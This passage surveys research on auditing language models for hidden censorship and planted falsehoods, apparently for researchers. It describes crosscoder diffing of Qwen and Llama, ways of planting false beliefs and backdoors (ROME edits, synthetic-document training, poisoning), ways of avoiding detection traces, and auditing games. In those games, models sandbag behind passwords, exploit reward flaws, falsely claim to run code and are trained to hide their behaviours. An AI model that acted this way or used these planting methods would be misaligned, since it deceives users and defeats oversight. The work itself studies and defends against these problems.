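Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. For each pair, they collected activations from a middle layer on 100 million matched tokens, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations.

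The software had to match tokens between the two models because models divide text differently. One model might treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". The software extended the shorter piece until both pieces covered the same text, then used each model's activations at the last token. This worked for over 99% of the texts in a sample. The crosscoder had 131,072 features, about 200 of which were active on any token, and the main version reserved 5% of the features for each model.

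The researchers found a feature in Qwen's reserved part that responds to text about Chinese dissidents, human rights and persecuted religious groups. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. When they strengthened the feature, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen answered more truthfully. The pattern held on average over 30 questions about China, while steering for the same feature in Llama had almost no effect. In Llama's reserved part, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority.

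The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, scored the answers about China for agreement with its government and for coherence, but not for accuracy. With the feature weakened, one answer about the events of 4 June 1989 opened with the claim that interpretations of the date "vary widely".

In the second pair, the researchers also found a party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. That model is a retrained Qwen3-8B, so the finding is weaker confirmation than it would be from an unrelated model. In GPT-OSS, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the lyrics or passages it was asked for.

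The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Jiralerspong and Bricken had guessed they would find political features, because the earlier search for forbidden topics had revealed political refusals, but they hadn't known that the two models differed in copyright refusals.

### How exclusive and how repeatable the features are

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether a reserved feature was exclusive to one model by training a separate linear map that translates one model's activations into the other's. They steered the first model with the feature and the second with its translation, and Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The political features all scored 5, the maximum, and reserved features generally scored higher than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder.

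A high exclusivity score may only mean that the translation failed, though. Features with the maximum score include ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather and leap years, and Qwen very likely has some way to represent a hiking trail. In one published example, a feature made Llama describe floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that an exclusive feature shows that the models represent something differently, not that the other model lacks the concept. The steering results are therefore stronger evidence of censorship than the exclusivity score.

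They also trained several crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, changing the share of reserved features or only the random starting point:

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
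| China's "debt trap" lending (Qwen) | No | No | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong (Qwen) | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | No | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |

The broad party-alignment feature appears consistently across training runs, but it isn't always specific or easy to find. In one run, the matching feature's label covered authoritarian governments in general. The ordinary crosscoder's version ranked only 1,898th for exclusivity, so someone reading the top thousand features would have missed it. The narrower features appear in some runs and not others, depending on the random starting point, so an auditor who trains one crosscoder and finds no feature about Taiwan can't conclude that the models treat Taiwan alike.

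### Later tests of the method

Other researchers have since tried crosscoders, but not on political content. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 36 dedicated and 12 ordinary crosscoders on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a copy trained to use software tools. Steering a single reserved feature raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. An ordinary crosscoder needed 33 features to raise it by 70 points. The tests used only 40 prompts each, too few to distinguish between these two gains.

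Reserving features therefore seems to make a difference between the two models easier to find without capturing more of it. When Shportko and colleagues penalised the use of reserved features, part of the tool-related signal moved into the shared ones, so an auditor who reads only the reserved features can miss part of a mechanism. A shared feature can also mark a difference if its directions in the two models don't line up, according to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

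Coverage can also be better for one model than for the other. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applied reserved features to two vision models, DINO and CLIP, and compared the result with features learned from each model separately. The joint version recovered 82% of DINO's features but only 53% of CLIP's, and it treated most of the CLIP features it did recover as shared. If the same happened with two language models, the audited model could be the one with poor coverage.

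Differences in design may add to the problem. Many of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared such a model with a conventional one and accounted for about 87% of the variation in their activations, but did not check what the features meant. Results also may not carry over between model families. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) found that the same post-training method changed features differently in different families.

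Crosscoders do not always beat simpler methods. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) found many more features specific to a chat model when they replaced the crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model alone, or on the difference between its activations and the base model's. Subtracting activations works only if the two models share a design. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that their own method can struggle when models share a design, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a crosscoder variant for such models.

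### A panel of models instead of a pair

When a feature appears in Qwen and not in Llama, either model could be the unusual one. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare the audited model with four others at once. They train one list of 65,536 features on the four panel models together and label those features once. To audit a fifth model, they keep the list fixed and fit only a new set of directions, which express the fifth model's activations in terms of the panel's features as well as possible. What remains is the residual:

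r = h − Dz

Here h contains the new model's activations, z contains the strengths of the panel's features on the same text, and D contains the fitted directions. Wu and Che then train a sparse autoencoder on r alone. Its features may represent something the new model has and the panel lacks.

The study used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To audit Qwen2.5-7B, it used the other four, Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, as the panel. It measured the fit by replacing Qwen's activations with the panel's reconstruction and checking how much Qwen's next-token predictions changed. The change was about seven times as large as when Qwen had been part of the panel. The fit was much better when Mistral was the model outside the panel. Qwen is evidently unlike the other four, but this measurement covers every kind of difference, and most of these differences may have nothing to do with politics.

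Wu and Che compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones about institutions to find residual features that were more active in the political ones. In Qwen, they found a cluster connected with emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, disputed elections and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Mistral had a comparable cluster with different themes, such as refusing permits for protests. They then suppressed Qwen's cluster while the model answered two sets of 20 political prompts, 50 times each. Refusals fell from 100% to 64% on one set, and answers that justified a policy by law and order fell from 100% to 42% on the other. Answers to 100 unrelated questions, on subjects such as recipes and computer code, hardly changed.

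This is good evidence that the cluster affects how Qwen answers these prompts, but weak evidence about Qwen's politics in general. The audit used prompts on which Qwen always refused or always gave the law-and-order answer, and it scored the responses with an automatic rubric. It also didn't measure whether any answer was false.

Nobody else can easily check this finding, because Wu and Che published only the totals. They withheld the prompts, the transcripts and the passages that activated the political features, and gave three reasons. The prompts were built to draw political content out of one model, and others could use them to do the same. Some of the subjects are legally sensitive in certain countries, and collaborators with ties there could be at risk. They also feared that people would quote the material without mentioning that the finding depends on the panel. The danger to collaborators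 is a serious reason, but the worry about quotation is less convincing, since readers who can't see the prompts have even less context. Researchers with a documented need can ask for the material, and an outside auditor could offer similar access.

Wu and Che also tested the method on behaviour they had planted. They trained Mistral and Qwen to promote an invented dessert, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles (an ancient account of planetary motion as circles upon circles) or to bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In every run, the top-ranked residual feature corresponded to the planted behaviour. On Mistral, an ordinary crosscoder ranked it ninth on average, and a sparse autoencoder trained on that model alone ranked it twelfth. But Wu and Che found the feature by comparing transcripts in which the model was already promoting the dessert with transcripts in which it wasn't. The test therefore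 shows that they can locate a behaviour someone has noticed, but not that they would have found the dessert without knowing what to look for.

### Reading thousands of features

Comparing two models with a crosscoder takes a modest amount of computing. For each pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken used three high-end NVIDIA processors for a day to collect activations and one for another day to train the crosscoder. Labelling took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each experiment, which would cost $5,000 even at one cent each. Wu and Che needed about 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts to search one new model for a planted objective, compared with 400 million tokens to train a new crosscoder. However, they first had to train the panel's features on 150 million tokens.

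The harder problem is the number of features to read. The 5% crosscoder produced 5,129 interpretable reserved features for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. Reading them all at one minute each would take a person nearly four working weeks. Claude therefore selected the features whose labels looked worrying, 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most of those concerned violence, sex, hacking and other ordinary safety subjects. Many also had near-duplicates among the other model's supposedly exclusive features, which suggests that they were false alarms.

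This shortcut works for censorship, which was on the list of concerns that Claude received. It would probably fail for a commercial falsehood. If a developer had trained a model to disparage a competitor's car, the label might be "results of car safety tests", which wouldn't suggest harm.

Comparing models' internal workings, like comparing their answers with a reference panel's, won't reveal a slant that all the models share. Comparing Qwen3-8B with the DeepSeek model built on it, for example, might well hide party alignment, and Wu and Che note that a panel with models closer to Qwen might have absorbed the political cluster. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with models of different origins.

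Both studies also used only small models. The largest had 20 billion parameters, while Qwen3.5-397B, one of the models from which researchers have already extracted suppressed facts, is about 20 times that size. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether party alignment came from deliberate training or from the data.

### Whether one altered fact would produce a feature

Party alignment affects answers on dozens of subjects. A false claim about one company would leave a much smaller trace, and a crosscoder would probably miss it.

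The subject may be too rare for the crosscoder to learn. If the company's name appears once in every 10 million tokens, the 100 million training tokens contain about ten mentions. Jiralerspong and Bricken count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and training then pushes it towards other passages that the crosscoder reconstructs badly, so a feature for this company would probably never form. Their crosscoder also left about 18% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a rare fact could easily be in that part.

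The falsehood may not need a new feature. A model trained to state that a certain car failed a safety test could represent the claim with one feature for the car and another for failing a test, and an honest model could have both features. The models would then differ in which features appear together, which a list of features found in only one model doesn't record.

Neither study tested a single altered fact, so this argument rests on how the method works, but the results on real models are consistent with it. The features for Taiwan and Hong Kong were missing from one run in three, even though both are much larger subjects than one company's safety record. The auditor could make a feature for a suspected company more likely by adding thousands of pages about it to the training text, but an auditor who already suspects the company could simply ask the model about it.

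### Comparing answers instead

If internal comparison mainly finds broad differences, an auditor may be able to find them more easily by comparing the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a claim, such as "model A uses more tables". A judge model then tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

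They compared this with a method based on *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which feeds both models' answers to a third model and looks for features that occur more often in one set. The two methods were about equally accurate. Both detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though it did so on only 3.4% of the test prompts. Both also detected an undocumented change between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite: the later release used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%.

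Kempf and colleagues' third test model had learned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, which never showed in the model's answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations might have revealed it, which is the best argument for the more resource-intensive internal methods. These methods have less of an advantage for narrow falsehoods, because a falsehood shows in the answers once someone asks the right question, though a thousand ordinary prompts are unlikely to include that question.

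Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, tested how well such comparisons recover a known difference. They instructed one of two copies of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, then asked both copies about other subjects. In every run, at least one of the differences their software reported matched the persona. They also compared a model before and after an edit to the facts stored in its weights. On prompts about personality and opinions, an average of 41 of 135 proposed differences passed their statistical test, so editing facts can also change a model's responses on other subjects. An auditor needs the unedited model to look for such side effects, though, and an outsider often won't have it.

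Automated comparison can also produce many false findings. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour. The methods' false discovery rates, meaning the expected share of reported patterns that aren't real, ranged from 40% to 95%. An auditor who published a list of such patterns would make many false accusations against the developer.

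Madras and colleagues tested a remedy that uses half the questions to find candidate patterns and the other half to check them. In effect, the auditor starts with $1 for each candidate and uses new answers to bet that the pattern is real. If it isn't, the bets make no money on average, so a large balance is evidence that the pattern is real. To keep the false discovery rate at or below α after testing K candidates, an auditor who reports k of them needs a balance of at least K/(kα) for each one reported. With 100 candidates, ten reported patterns and a limit of 10%, that is $100 each.

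This check reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average, because the auditor had fewer questions left for searching and had to meet a higher standard of proof. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, recovers some of these discoveries by setting the standard according to how many candidates the auditor actually tested. An auditor could check crosscoder features the same way, by turning each feature's label into a prediction about the model's answers and testing it on questions that were not used to find the feature.

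## Planting falsehoods on purpose to test detection

Nobody knows how many false claims Qwen3 or any other commercial model contains, so an audit of one can't show what share of them it found. Measuring a detection rate requires a model with known falsehoods, and the surest way for researchers to get such a model is to plant the falsehoods themselves. They can then give models to people who don't know what was planted and count how often those people find it. If some of the models are harmless, the researchers can also count false accusations.

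### Three ways to plant a falsehood

Editing a model's weights directly is the quickest. The best-known technique, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Marie Curie", "discovered" and "radium". Its designers supposed that some middle layers work like a lookup table, in which a pattern representing the subject retrieves information about her. ROME changes one grid of weights, W, in one of those layers:

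W′ = W + uvᵀ

If k is the pattern that enters the layer, the layer now outputs Wk + u(v·k). The product v·k is large when k represents Marie Curie and close to zero for most other subjects. The edit therefore pushes answers about Curie towards a new object, such as krypton, and has little effect on most other answers.

Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, describe a 2023 demonstration in which they used ROME on GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered another question correctly. They put it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name one letter away from that of the original developer. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. That is a weak test, since nobody would expect questions about toxic language to reveal a false claim about the moon. (Their company,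 Mithril Security, was also about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from.)

Broader benchmarks are little better at detecting planted falsehoods. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that planting misinformation in Llama 3 8B with ROME lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 61.1% on one general-knowledge test and from 33.0% to 31.9% on another, while one reasoning score stayed at 99.6%. A benchmark averages over many questions, and a narrow falsehood may not change the answer to any of them.

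Synthetic-document fine-tuning is slower and works more like ordinary learning. Researchers have a language model write thousands of news stories, textbook passages and papers that treat the false claim as true, then train the target model to predict this text, as in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true, including reasons and consequences. They mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without precautions like this, the model brought up the planted subject in answers to unrelated questions, much as Grok did with South Africa.

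The third way is to poison text that a developer will later train on, so that the developer unknowingly does the planting. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, even though the largest was trained on over 40 times as much text as the smallest.

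That result is about backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. It doesn't show that 250 documents can make a model deny the moon landing. An invented trigger occurs nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents, whereas thousands of true accounts contradict a false claim about a famous event. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested false facts by continuing the pretraining of finished models on poisoned text. Even at poison ratios of 90% and 100%, the models gave the false answer only 55% to 64% of the time. Their preferences hardly moved for long stretches, then changed suddenly. Neither experiment measured how much poisoned text it would take to plant a falsehood about an obscure company.

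*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that outsiders could use comments on public websites to plant material in about 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training collections. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up about half that percentage of one of those collections. An auditor who finds a planted falsehood in a company's model therefore can't assume that the company put it there.

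### How deeply planted beliefs take hold

Researchers in this field say a model "believes" a claim when it behaves as though the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues broke this down into three tests: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true claims. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible recent events, some were technical errors (people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F), and some contradicted basic science (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each claim, they compared three ways of planting it: synthetic documents, a persuasive system prompt, and AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME.

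Document training planted false claims most effectively. The model trained on a false claim about baking cakes used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its estimates of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Most document-trained models kept to the planted claim even when the researchers told them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Most also kept to it through four rounds of argument with Claude 4 Sonnet, and some tried to persuade Claude. Models given the claim only in a system prompt used it widely but often abandoned it under pressure. The edited models typically picked up only one aspect of the claim.

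Longer reasoning didn't help much either. In one case, Qwen3-32B identified 350°F as the common advice and evaluated it in its reasoning, but still answered 450°F.

Models trained on absurd claims were more likely to reject them when challenged. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to find the mistake in a passage that stated it.

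The probe results are the most discouraging for auditors. Slocum and colleagues found that truth probes trained on general-knowledge questions mostly classified the planted claims as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then gave the probes an unfair advantage by planting 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, training a probe on nearly all of them, and testing it on a claim it hadn't seen. This probe caught most of the falsehoods, possibly because the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often. But it missed every false claim about events after the model's training text ended, and three of the five about earlier events. A false claim that a competitor's car failed a safety test would probably resemble these plausible claims about events.

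Edits are shallower because they leave the original fact in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that an edited layer produces an exaggerated signal, and later layers attend to it at the expense of the true answer. The original GPT-2 XL gave its own answers an average probability of 4.5%, while the ROME-edited version gave the planted answers 87%. The researchers looked for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits. Setting about 5% to 15% of the edited layer's weights to zero made three models prefer the true answer again for 68% to 82% of the edits not used to choose those weights. This suppression also explains why edited models fail to carry a change through to related facts.

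In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief inside Qwen3-8B. They translated its middle-layer activations into the words those activations pointed towards and counted words like "false" and "wrong", in English and Chinese. Many such words appeared when the original model processed a false claim, but not when a copy trained on documents about that claim processed it. Many still appeared when the copy processed false claims it hadn't trained on.

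Those copies scored about as well as the original on three standard benchmarks, but they had become worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up mineral. An auditor could look for this defect without knowing the subject of the planted falsehoods. However, Sutradhar and Roger measured it as damage, not as a method of detection. An honest model that had been trained badly might also show it.

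This limits how much lie detectors can help an audit. As *Did you lie?* (2026) points out, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise.

### Recognising an edited fact

Edited facts, at least, can often be detected because the model is overconfident about them. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) used this overconfidence to train a classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. For each fact, the classifier received the model's last-layer activations and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. Each range covers two sets of facts.

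| Editing method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| ROME (one fact at a time) | 93–97% | 91–98% |
| MEMIT (many facts at once) | 74–75% | 78–89% |
| MEND (a second network computes the change) | 54–73% | 59–81% |
| MALMEN (the same, for many facts) | 68–70% | 62–76% |
| No edit, as a check | 50% | 46–48% |

The classifier also worked on fine-tuned models. After training on edits to the original GPT-2 XL, it scored 95% on ROME edits to an instruction-tuned version.

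However, the detector requires knowing the editing method in advance and having a list of facts to check. For MALMEN, the score fell as low as 7% when the detector was trained on one set of facts and tested on the other. The study did not test ordinary fine-tuning, so it offers no evidence about fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, didn't need the list. Their program identifies the new object, the "krypton" in the Curie example, from the edited weights alone. For each model, they trained it on 600 edits to that model and tested it on others. It was right for 89% to almost 100% of ROME-style edits, depending on the model, and for at least 85% when the edits involved kinds of fact that weren't in its training data.

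One method for undoing an edit needs no training. It splits the edited weight matrix into components ranked by strength and removes the few strongest, where the edit tends to be. This restored the original answer in up to 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen2.5. An auditor could try it on a suspect model and see which answers change.

The oldest of those three models was the easiest to repair, which isn't an encouraging trend. A developer with a training pipeline has little reason to use ROME, so these methods are better suited to catching someone who has tampered with a popular model and re-uploaded it.

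### Traces left by fine-tuning

For falsehoods planted through synthetic documents, comparing the altered model with its original gives the best results. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 altered models, 20 of which contained planted falsehoods. They ran each model and its original on the openings of 10,000 random web pages, subtracted the original's activations from the altered model's, and averaged the differences. The average reflected the planted subject even though the pages were unrelated to it. When the researchers added it to the cake model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about a method for baking cakes.

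They then gave this material to an agent based on GPT-5 and let it ask both models five questions. The agent identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

For the planted falsehoods, a broad identification meant naming the topic, such as cake baking. Identifying the specifics was much harder. The agent with the differences earned a high grade for detail on 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so on 1%. Knowing the topic is still very useful to an auditor, who can then ask the model about cakes and check its answers against a cookbook.

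But developers can easily avoid leaving these traces. Minder and colleagues attribute them to overfitting on training documents that were all about the same thing. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, none of their agents averaged above the lowest passing grade, and the planted belief remained fairly strong in most of the small models they tested. Slocum and colleagues used the same one-to-one mixture to plant the beliefs that stood up so well to questioning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

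### Blind auditing games

In a blind auditing game, one team alters models and another investigates them without knowing how they were altered. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential one in 2025, using a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it. Three of the four investigating teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

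The UK AI Security Institute and its partners made the game harder by including harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the investigators received five models. Two were "sandbagging", meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could, unless the question contained a password. The other three were harmless. The opposing team had also given models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to attract suspicion.

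Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit it. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one further tool at a time.

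In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later gave known behaviours to hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a small set of extra weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. When added to a copy with an unknown behaviour, the same weights often make it describe that behaviour too.

| Investigator | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues' team, 160 person-hours | Prompts, transcripts, activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
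| The same team, 80 more person-hours | Retraining with up to 16 examples | 2 of 5 |
| AuditBench agent | Chat only | 36% |
| AuditBench agent | Chat, and a helper model that writes plain text for the target to continue | 58% |
| AuditBench agent | Chat and an introspection adapter | 59% |

In the first round, the team classified only one of Taylor and colleagues' five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging ones. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. Retraining on a single worked example was enough to bring both sandbagging models up to full performance, but retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

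In AuditBench, the agent's success rate varied widely with how the models had been trained. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded with 51% of these models. It succeeded with 22% of the models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, and for these no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Tools that read activations generally did worse than tools that generated varied prompts, partly because the agent often had the right clue but failed to interpret it.

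Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the adapter may be only a slight advance. The adapters also produce false positives. They attributed sandbagging to the two models from Taylor and colleagues' game in 33% of answers, but also did so in 16% of answers for other models, which weren't sandbagging.

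Some individual successes are more impressive than the averages. One AuditBench model praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting with the model. When a tool had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who introduced themselves as Anthropic staff. The agent then tested users with different employers and, for one version of the model, identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. A censorship auditor would want to find similar triggers, such as an answer that changes only for users who say they are journalists.

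None of the 14 behaviours is a single false claim, though. The closest are quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing references on AI safety. Either can appear in far more conversations than a single false claim could.

### Are planted falsehoods too easy to find?

Several researchers who run these experiments worry that planted behaviour is easier to find than behaviour in real cases. Minder and colleagues have the best evidence for this, since their traces came from a kind of training that no company would use to build a product. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely. Casademunt and colleagues shared this worry, so they studied the censorship already present in Qwen3.

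The usual defense of planting falsehoods is that auditors have no complete list of the falsehoods in real cases. If Qwen3 also contains a falsehood about a Danish shipping firm, for example, the test that Casademunt and colleagues built could not have counted it as missed.

Planted behaviour can also be hard to detect. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the opponents trained their models specifically to defeat the investigators. Taylor and colleagues think this may have made the models harder to catch than ones that had picked up the same behaviour by accident. A company hiding a falsehood on purpose would be in the same position as the opponents.

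Failures in these tests should therefore carry more weight than successes. A method that misses a crudely planted falsehood will very likely miss a careful one too, while a method that finds it has only passed an easy test and still needs a harder one. So the failures of the truth probes count for more than the 91% that Minder and colleagues report.

Testing a detection method on both planted and natural behaviours is better than testing it on either alone. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, using training to check whether a model has a suspected behaviour. They train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let the training change only a small, random part of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour hidden in it learns to show it easily under this restriction, while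 a model without it has difficulty. Because some behaviours are easier to learn than others, they divide the resulting score by the score after unrestricted training.

The technique distinguished seven AuditBench models, chosen because they showed the behaviour clearly, from the original Qwen3-14B. It was also tested on a naturally occurring behaviour in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code, though only in response to prompts that are hard to find. Using 5% of the adjustable weights, the technique recovered 0.64 of the full score for that behaviour. It recovered none for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model.

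An auditor could in principle use this technique to compare a suspected false claim about one company with a similar claim about another, but the auditor must already have a suspicion to test. Kane and colleagues tested the technique only on general behaviours and did not compare it with other techniques in a realistic audit.

### Results that depend on the original model

The most successful comparisons require the model as it was before the alteration, which outsiders often don't have. Minder and colleagues' method needs it, although for five planted falsehoods in two small models, the version from before post-training worked about as well. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) tries to recover edited facts from the weights before and after the edit, and also assumes a list of candidate facts that includes the right one. The program that names the new object in an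 edit doesn't need the suspect model's original weights, but an auditor would struggle to make the 600 practice edits without a clean copy. Deleting the strongest components of a weight grid, prompting the model in varied ways and checking its answers against the facts all work without the original. Kane and colleagues' technique can also work without it, by comparing several behaviours in one model.

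Whether an auditor has a clean copy to compare against depends on whom they suspect. If they think a stranger has tampered with a copy of Llama, they can compare it with the version Meta released, but they can't trust that version if they suspect Meta. A published base model helps only if the falsehood was added in post-training. If it was in the pretraining text, even the company may not have a clean version.

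Shenoy and colleagues tested introspection adapters on two AuditBench behaviours. The adapter reported the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when models acquired them after the adapter's training, and in 8% and 10% when models had them from the start. An outsider auditing a developer's own release faces the second situation.

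## Why a clean result cannot prove that nothing is hidden

An audit may find no falsehoods because the model contains none or because the auditor asked the wrong questions. An auditor can calculate how likely a set of questions is to miss a falsehood of a given rarity. The calculation is valid only if the model gives an auditor the same answers as everyone else.

### Random questions and targeted ones

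Suppose that a share p of all the questions people might ask would expose a falsehood. One random question misses it with probability 1 − p, and n random questions all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one question in 100,000 would expose the falsehood, an auditor who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 9.5% chance of finding it. The auditor would need to ask about 300,000 questions to have a 95% chance. If users asked the model 10 million questions a day, it would still give the false answer about 100 times a day.

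These figures assume that someone notices each false answer. If a judge model recognises only half of them, the auditor needs about 600,000 questions.

An auditor who suspects the right subject needs far fewer questions. If a model states a falsehood 30% of the time when someone asks about it, asking ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of eliciting it at least once. If the model states it only 1% of the time, asking about 300 times gives a 95% chance.

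Repeating a question helps only if its subject is the one the developer tampered with. If the auditor's list has a 50% chance of including that subject, the audit has at most a 50% chance of success, however often the auditor repeats the questions. It can therefore make sense to ask about more facts and repeat each question fewer times. With 10,000 questions, an auditor could ask about 1,000 facts ten times each or 2,000 facts five times each. The second plan covers twice as many facts, and if the model gives a false answer about one of them 30% of the time, the auditor still has an 83% chance of catching it.

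### False alarms

A longer list also produces more false accusations. Suppose an auditor tests 2,000 facts and flags each one on which the model does significantly worse than the reference panel, at the 5% level. Even if the model is no worse than the panel on any of them, chance will produce about 100 flags. If the test also catches three planted falsehoods, the auditor will have about 103 flags, of which only three are correct.

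The simplest remedy is to test the flagged facts again with new answers. About five of the 100 chance flags will recur in a second test, and probably none will recur in a third. A real falsehood will usually be flagged in both retests if the auditor asks about it often enough.

The auditor can also set a stricter standard from the start, for example by dividing the 5% by the number of facts, which leaves a 0.0025% chance of a false flag for each fact. Suppose an honest model gives a wrong answer 1% of the time by accident. If the auditor asks about each fact ten times, it would then take at least four false answers to flag one, and a falsehood told 30% of the time would be caught only 35% of the time. If the auditor asks 30 times, the threshold would be five false answers, and the chance of catching the falsehood would return to 97%. But asking 30 times about each of 2,000 facts takes 60,000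 questions.

Neither remedy removes ordinary mistakes, because a model that learned a wrong date will probably repeat it. If the model is consistently wrong about 2% of the facts, these mistakes add another 40 flags. If most models in the reference panel give the same wrong date, the cause is more likely an error in widely used training text than something this developer did.

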